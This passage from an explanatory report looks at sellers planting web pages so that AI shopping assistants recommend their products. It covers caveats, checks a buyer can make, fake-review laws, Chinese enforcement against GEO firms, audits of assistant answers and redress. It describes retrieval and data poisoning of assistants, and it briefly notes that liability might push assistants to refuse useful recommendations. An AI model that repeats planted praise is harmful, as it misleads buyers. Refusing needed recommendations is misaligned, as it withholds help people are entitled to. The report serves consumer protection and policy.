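A caveat that is three times as common on wrong answers as on right ones still leaves users worse off. There are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so most of the caveats appear on right answers. With these numbers, the caveat helps only if it is more than about 4.4 times as common on wrong answers. The ratio can be lower where following a wrong answer does much more harm than not following a right one, as with the alarm.

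The calculation assumes that people respond to a caveat by disregarding the answer. Some check it instead. In the medical experiment, expressions of doubt led people to check other sources and raised their accuracy. A caveat that names the gap, such as the missing test of the heart-rate sensor, seems more promising than a general line at the bottom saying that AI can make mistakes, because it at least tells people what to look for. But none of the experiments described earlier gave shoppers a count of separate origins, so the effect of including one is unknown. Colored highlighting of doubtful passages has also helped people catch errors, but only when the model's confidence tracked its accuracy.

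Wen and colleagues answer the objection by keeping labels rare. An assistant would disclose a commercial tie only when it finds a clear signal, such as a link that pays the website a commission or a sponsored tag. It would add that the tie doesn't make the claim wrong. They want platforms to test the wording in experiments before using it widely. Their approach would avoid many false alarms, but it would miss the sellers who matter most here, such as ErgoChair, which has no reason to tag the blogs it commissions.

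### Checks a buyer can make

Readers can start by opening the sources, but a planted page will agree with the answer, so they also need to look at what each page adds. A reviewer who used the chair can usually report something the maker didn't, such as a measurement, a photograph of a worn armrest or a complaint. This is the check on names and numbers done by a person, and it has the same weakness, because a language model can easily invent such a complaint.

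The next step is to trace a claim to its origin. A shopper can search for a distinctive phrase, such as "whisper-quiet tilt", in quotation marks and look for the earliest page that uses it. If that page is a press release, the later pages may add nothing about the tilt. Similar praise from several unfamiliar sites in the same week is a warning sign, though an honest product launch can produce the same pattern.

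The most useful source is one with no stake in the result, such as a consumer organization that buys the products it tests, or an official register that lists an alarm's certificate number. One good page from such a source can outweigh all the others. People don't always look for one. In the Yonder/FCA survey, between 13% and 21% of people who had used AI to shop for a financial product, depending on the product, then spoke to someone at the provider or another financial firm. Staff at these firms can correct a misunderstanding, but they may also have something to sell.

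A second chatbot can help catch errors the first one made itself, such as an invented model number, but not false claims that both took from the same planted pages. Caixin quotes an academic, I Lo-fen, who advises investors to compare several AI tools and make them cite their sources. Citations make the comparison useful because they show whether the second assistant found new evidence, such as a laboratory test that the first one missed.

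Checking advice takes time, and for most purchases it isn't worth it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a seller manipulated the advice on a chair, the buyer would lose £40 by following it, and 15 minutes of checking catches half of such cases. Checking then saves £2 on average, so people are probably right to skip it for a purchase like this. The possible loss is much larger for an alarm, a supplement or a pension, and buyers of these are also the least likely to discover a mistake through later experience.

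The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four regulators. Its *Call for Input* (2026) suggests that leaving AI risks entirely to individual consumers may not be efficient, because relying on terms, conditions and repeated consent assumes more interest and understanding than people realistically have.

### Paid influence and fake reviews

Much deceptive GEO is already illegal. In the US, paid adverts need clear labels, and the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones. It also bans companies from presenting review sites they control as independent, a practice that closely matches ErgoChair's plan.

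The UK banned fake reviews and paid reviews that conceal the payment in April 2025, when the consumer part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act took effect. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to keep fake ones out, and the competition regulator can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The duty also covers information derived from reviews, so it might apply to an assistant that summarizes them. EU countries have had to apply a ban on fake reviews since May 2022, under changes to the directive on unfair commercial practices. The directive also bans search services from hiding the fact that a seller paid for a higher ranking.

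These laws make manipulation riskier for sellers who have a reputation and assets to lose, but they do less to deter sellers who are abroad or can't be identified. They also apply more clearly to the original page than to the AI answer. A blogger may disclose a payment correctly, and an assistant may then repeat the praise without the disclosure. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend disclosure duties to AI answers and to make clear that hidden commercial influence in them can count as deceptive marketing. Disclosure does less well on the second test, since the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment hardly changed what people chose.

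### What China has done since March 2026

CCTV's broadcast about the Apollo-9 aired on March 15. Ten days later, China's market regulator, 市场监管总局 (2026), issued a notice telling local offices how to enforce the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which had taken effect the previous October. The regulator called for tougher action on false promotion and fake reviews. The notice covers many other subjects and doesn't mention GEO, so it may be unrelated to the broadcast.

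The steps taken in April were more relevant to the problem. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on key tasks* describes a six-month campaign on online advertising, announced on April 20. Its targets included AI-generated adverts and promotion through networks of rented social media accounts, which can easily be used to fake agreement. On April 30, the internet regulator began a separate four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) mentions disinformation and checks on training data, and MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) adds that the first phase covered data poisoning and weak labelling of AI-generated content.

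The industry has also written rules for itself. More than 40 organizations backed an initiative for responsible GEO in April, according to the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily, whose own research arm started it. In June, the research arm published a guide to forbidden practices, written with GEO specialists. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes national standards that cover manipulation, contracts, pricing, and how firms measure visibility in AI answers. The standards are voluntary, so they mostly help clients who want an honest supplier to find one.

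Regulators have punished at least one GEO firm. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small provider 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, for working out what AI systems pick up and inventing rankings in bulk. The revised law no longer sets a minimum fine for false promotion, which may explain the amount. According to Lv, in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, one provider quoted 3,600 yuan a quarter to promote one keyword. At that price, a quarter's revenue from 14 keywords would cover the fine. The fine could hurt a small firm but would matter little to one with 200 clients.

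Chinese lawyers disagree about whether existing law is enough. Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted by Caixin, says advertising and competition laws don't clearly address AI-generated content, and he wants new legislation and higher penalties. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, think the laws exist but are hard to apply. They argue that someone who invents a ranking has broken the rules on false promotion even if no assistant repeated it and no consumer believed it. A prosecutor would therefore not need to reconstruct how a page got into an answer.

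Their hard case is a company that floods the web with statements that are selective but not plainly false. The authorities would have to show that the campaign as a whole misled people, and might have to link it to what assistants said. In the law journal article *论生成式引擎优化的经济法规制*, 葛 (2026) proposes judging GEO by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. The proportionality test could catch a flood of accurate praise, though courts would have to decide what amount is disproportionate.

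陈 and 朱 would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled, knew and gained. The client who ordered the fake ranking would normally bear most of it, and the GEO firm could not avoid its share by saying it only provided a technical service. The assistant's developer would not be automatically liable for whatever the assistant cites, or automatically excused. They also warn that deleting the original article may not be enough, because reposts and cached copies can still influence answers. Their first priority is for each party to keep records of what it published, where and when. Such records could show that ten separately written reviews came from the same source, which a text filter can't detect.

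### Auditing the answers

An auditor can test an assistant from outside by asking the same questions repeatedly and recording the answers. Wen and colleagues suggest asking several assistants a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks and then weekly, and logging which products and websites appear, how prominently and for how long. They estimate that an audit through the developers' APIs would cost roughly $50–300.

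Auditors need to ask the same question many times because answers vary so much by chance. If an assistant normally names ErgoChair in 20% of answers and a campaign raises that to 30%, an auditor would need about 290 answers from before the campaign and 290 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. 陈 and 朱 similarly argue that in legal cases, one screenshot of a suspicious answer shouldn't count as conclusive evidence.

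ChatGPT's API and its website display mostly different sources, so a cheap audit that uses the API may examine sources shoppers never see. An audit can also show that assistants suddenly started recommending ErgoChair more often, but not who, if anyone, paid for that or whether the chair improved. Wen and colleagues therefore want developers to give auditors controlled access and aggregate reports on which websites their systems can retrieve. If developers acted on the results, audits would make manipulation harder to sustain. Audits would help shoppers only if someone published the results in a usable form, and the scores would need regular updates as the assistants changed.

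### Redress

When prevention fails, a buyer may want compensation, but only 40% of UK bank customers in the Yonder/FCA survey (and 43% of all AI users) knew they would have no formal redress after bad investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. In the same survey, 67% of respondents were highly concerned that AI in financial services could leave them unprotected if something went wrong. Many people therefore worry about protection without knowing whether they have it.

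The question was about investments, and shopping is somewhat different. A shopper whose chair arrives broken can normally claim against the shop, whoever recommended it, but one who paid £100 too much for a sound chair has probably lost the money.

In June 2026, the DRCF asked whether clear complaint routes and an ombudsman would raise consumers' confidence. It also asked whether regulators should impose strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm even if it had not been careless. It accepted responses to those questions until July 3, and on wider policy tools, such as cooling-off periods, until September 2.

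Strict liability would give developers a direct financial reason to keep planted pages out of their answers. It might also make them refuse to recommend anything risky, including products that people need. It would not help people tell a good answer from a bad one, and people who know they will get a refund have less reason to check. That matters much more for an alarm than for a chair, because no refund makes up for an alarm that fails to sound during a leak.
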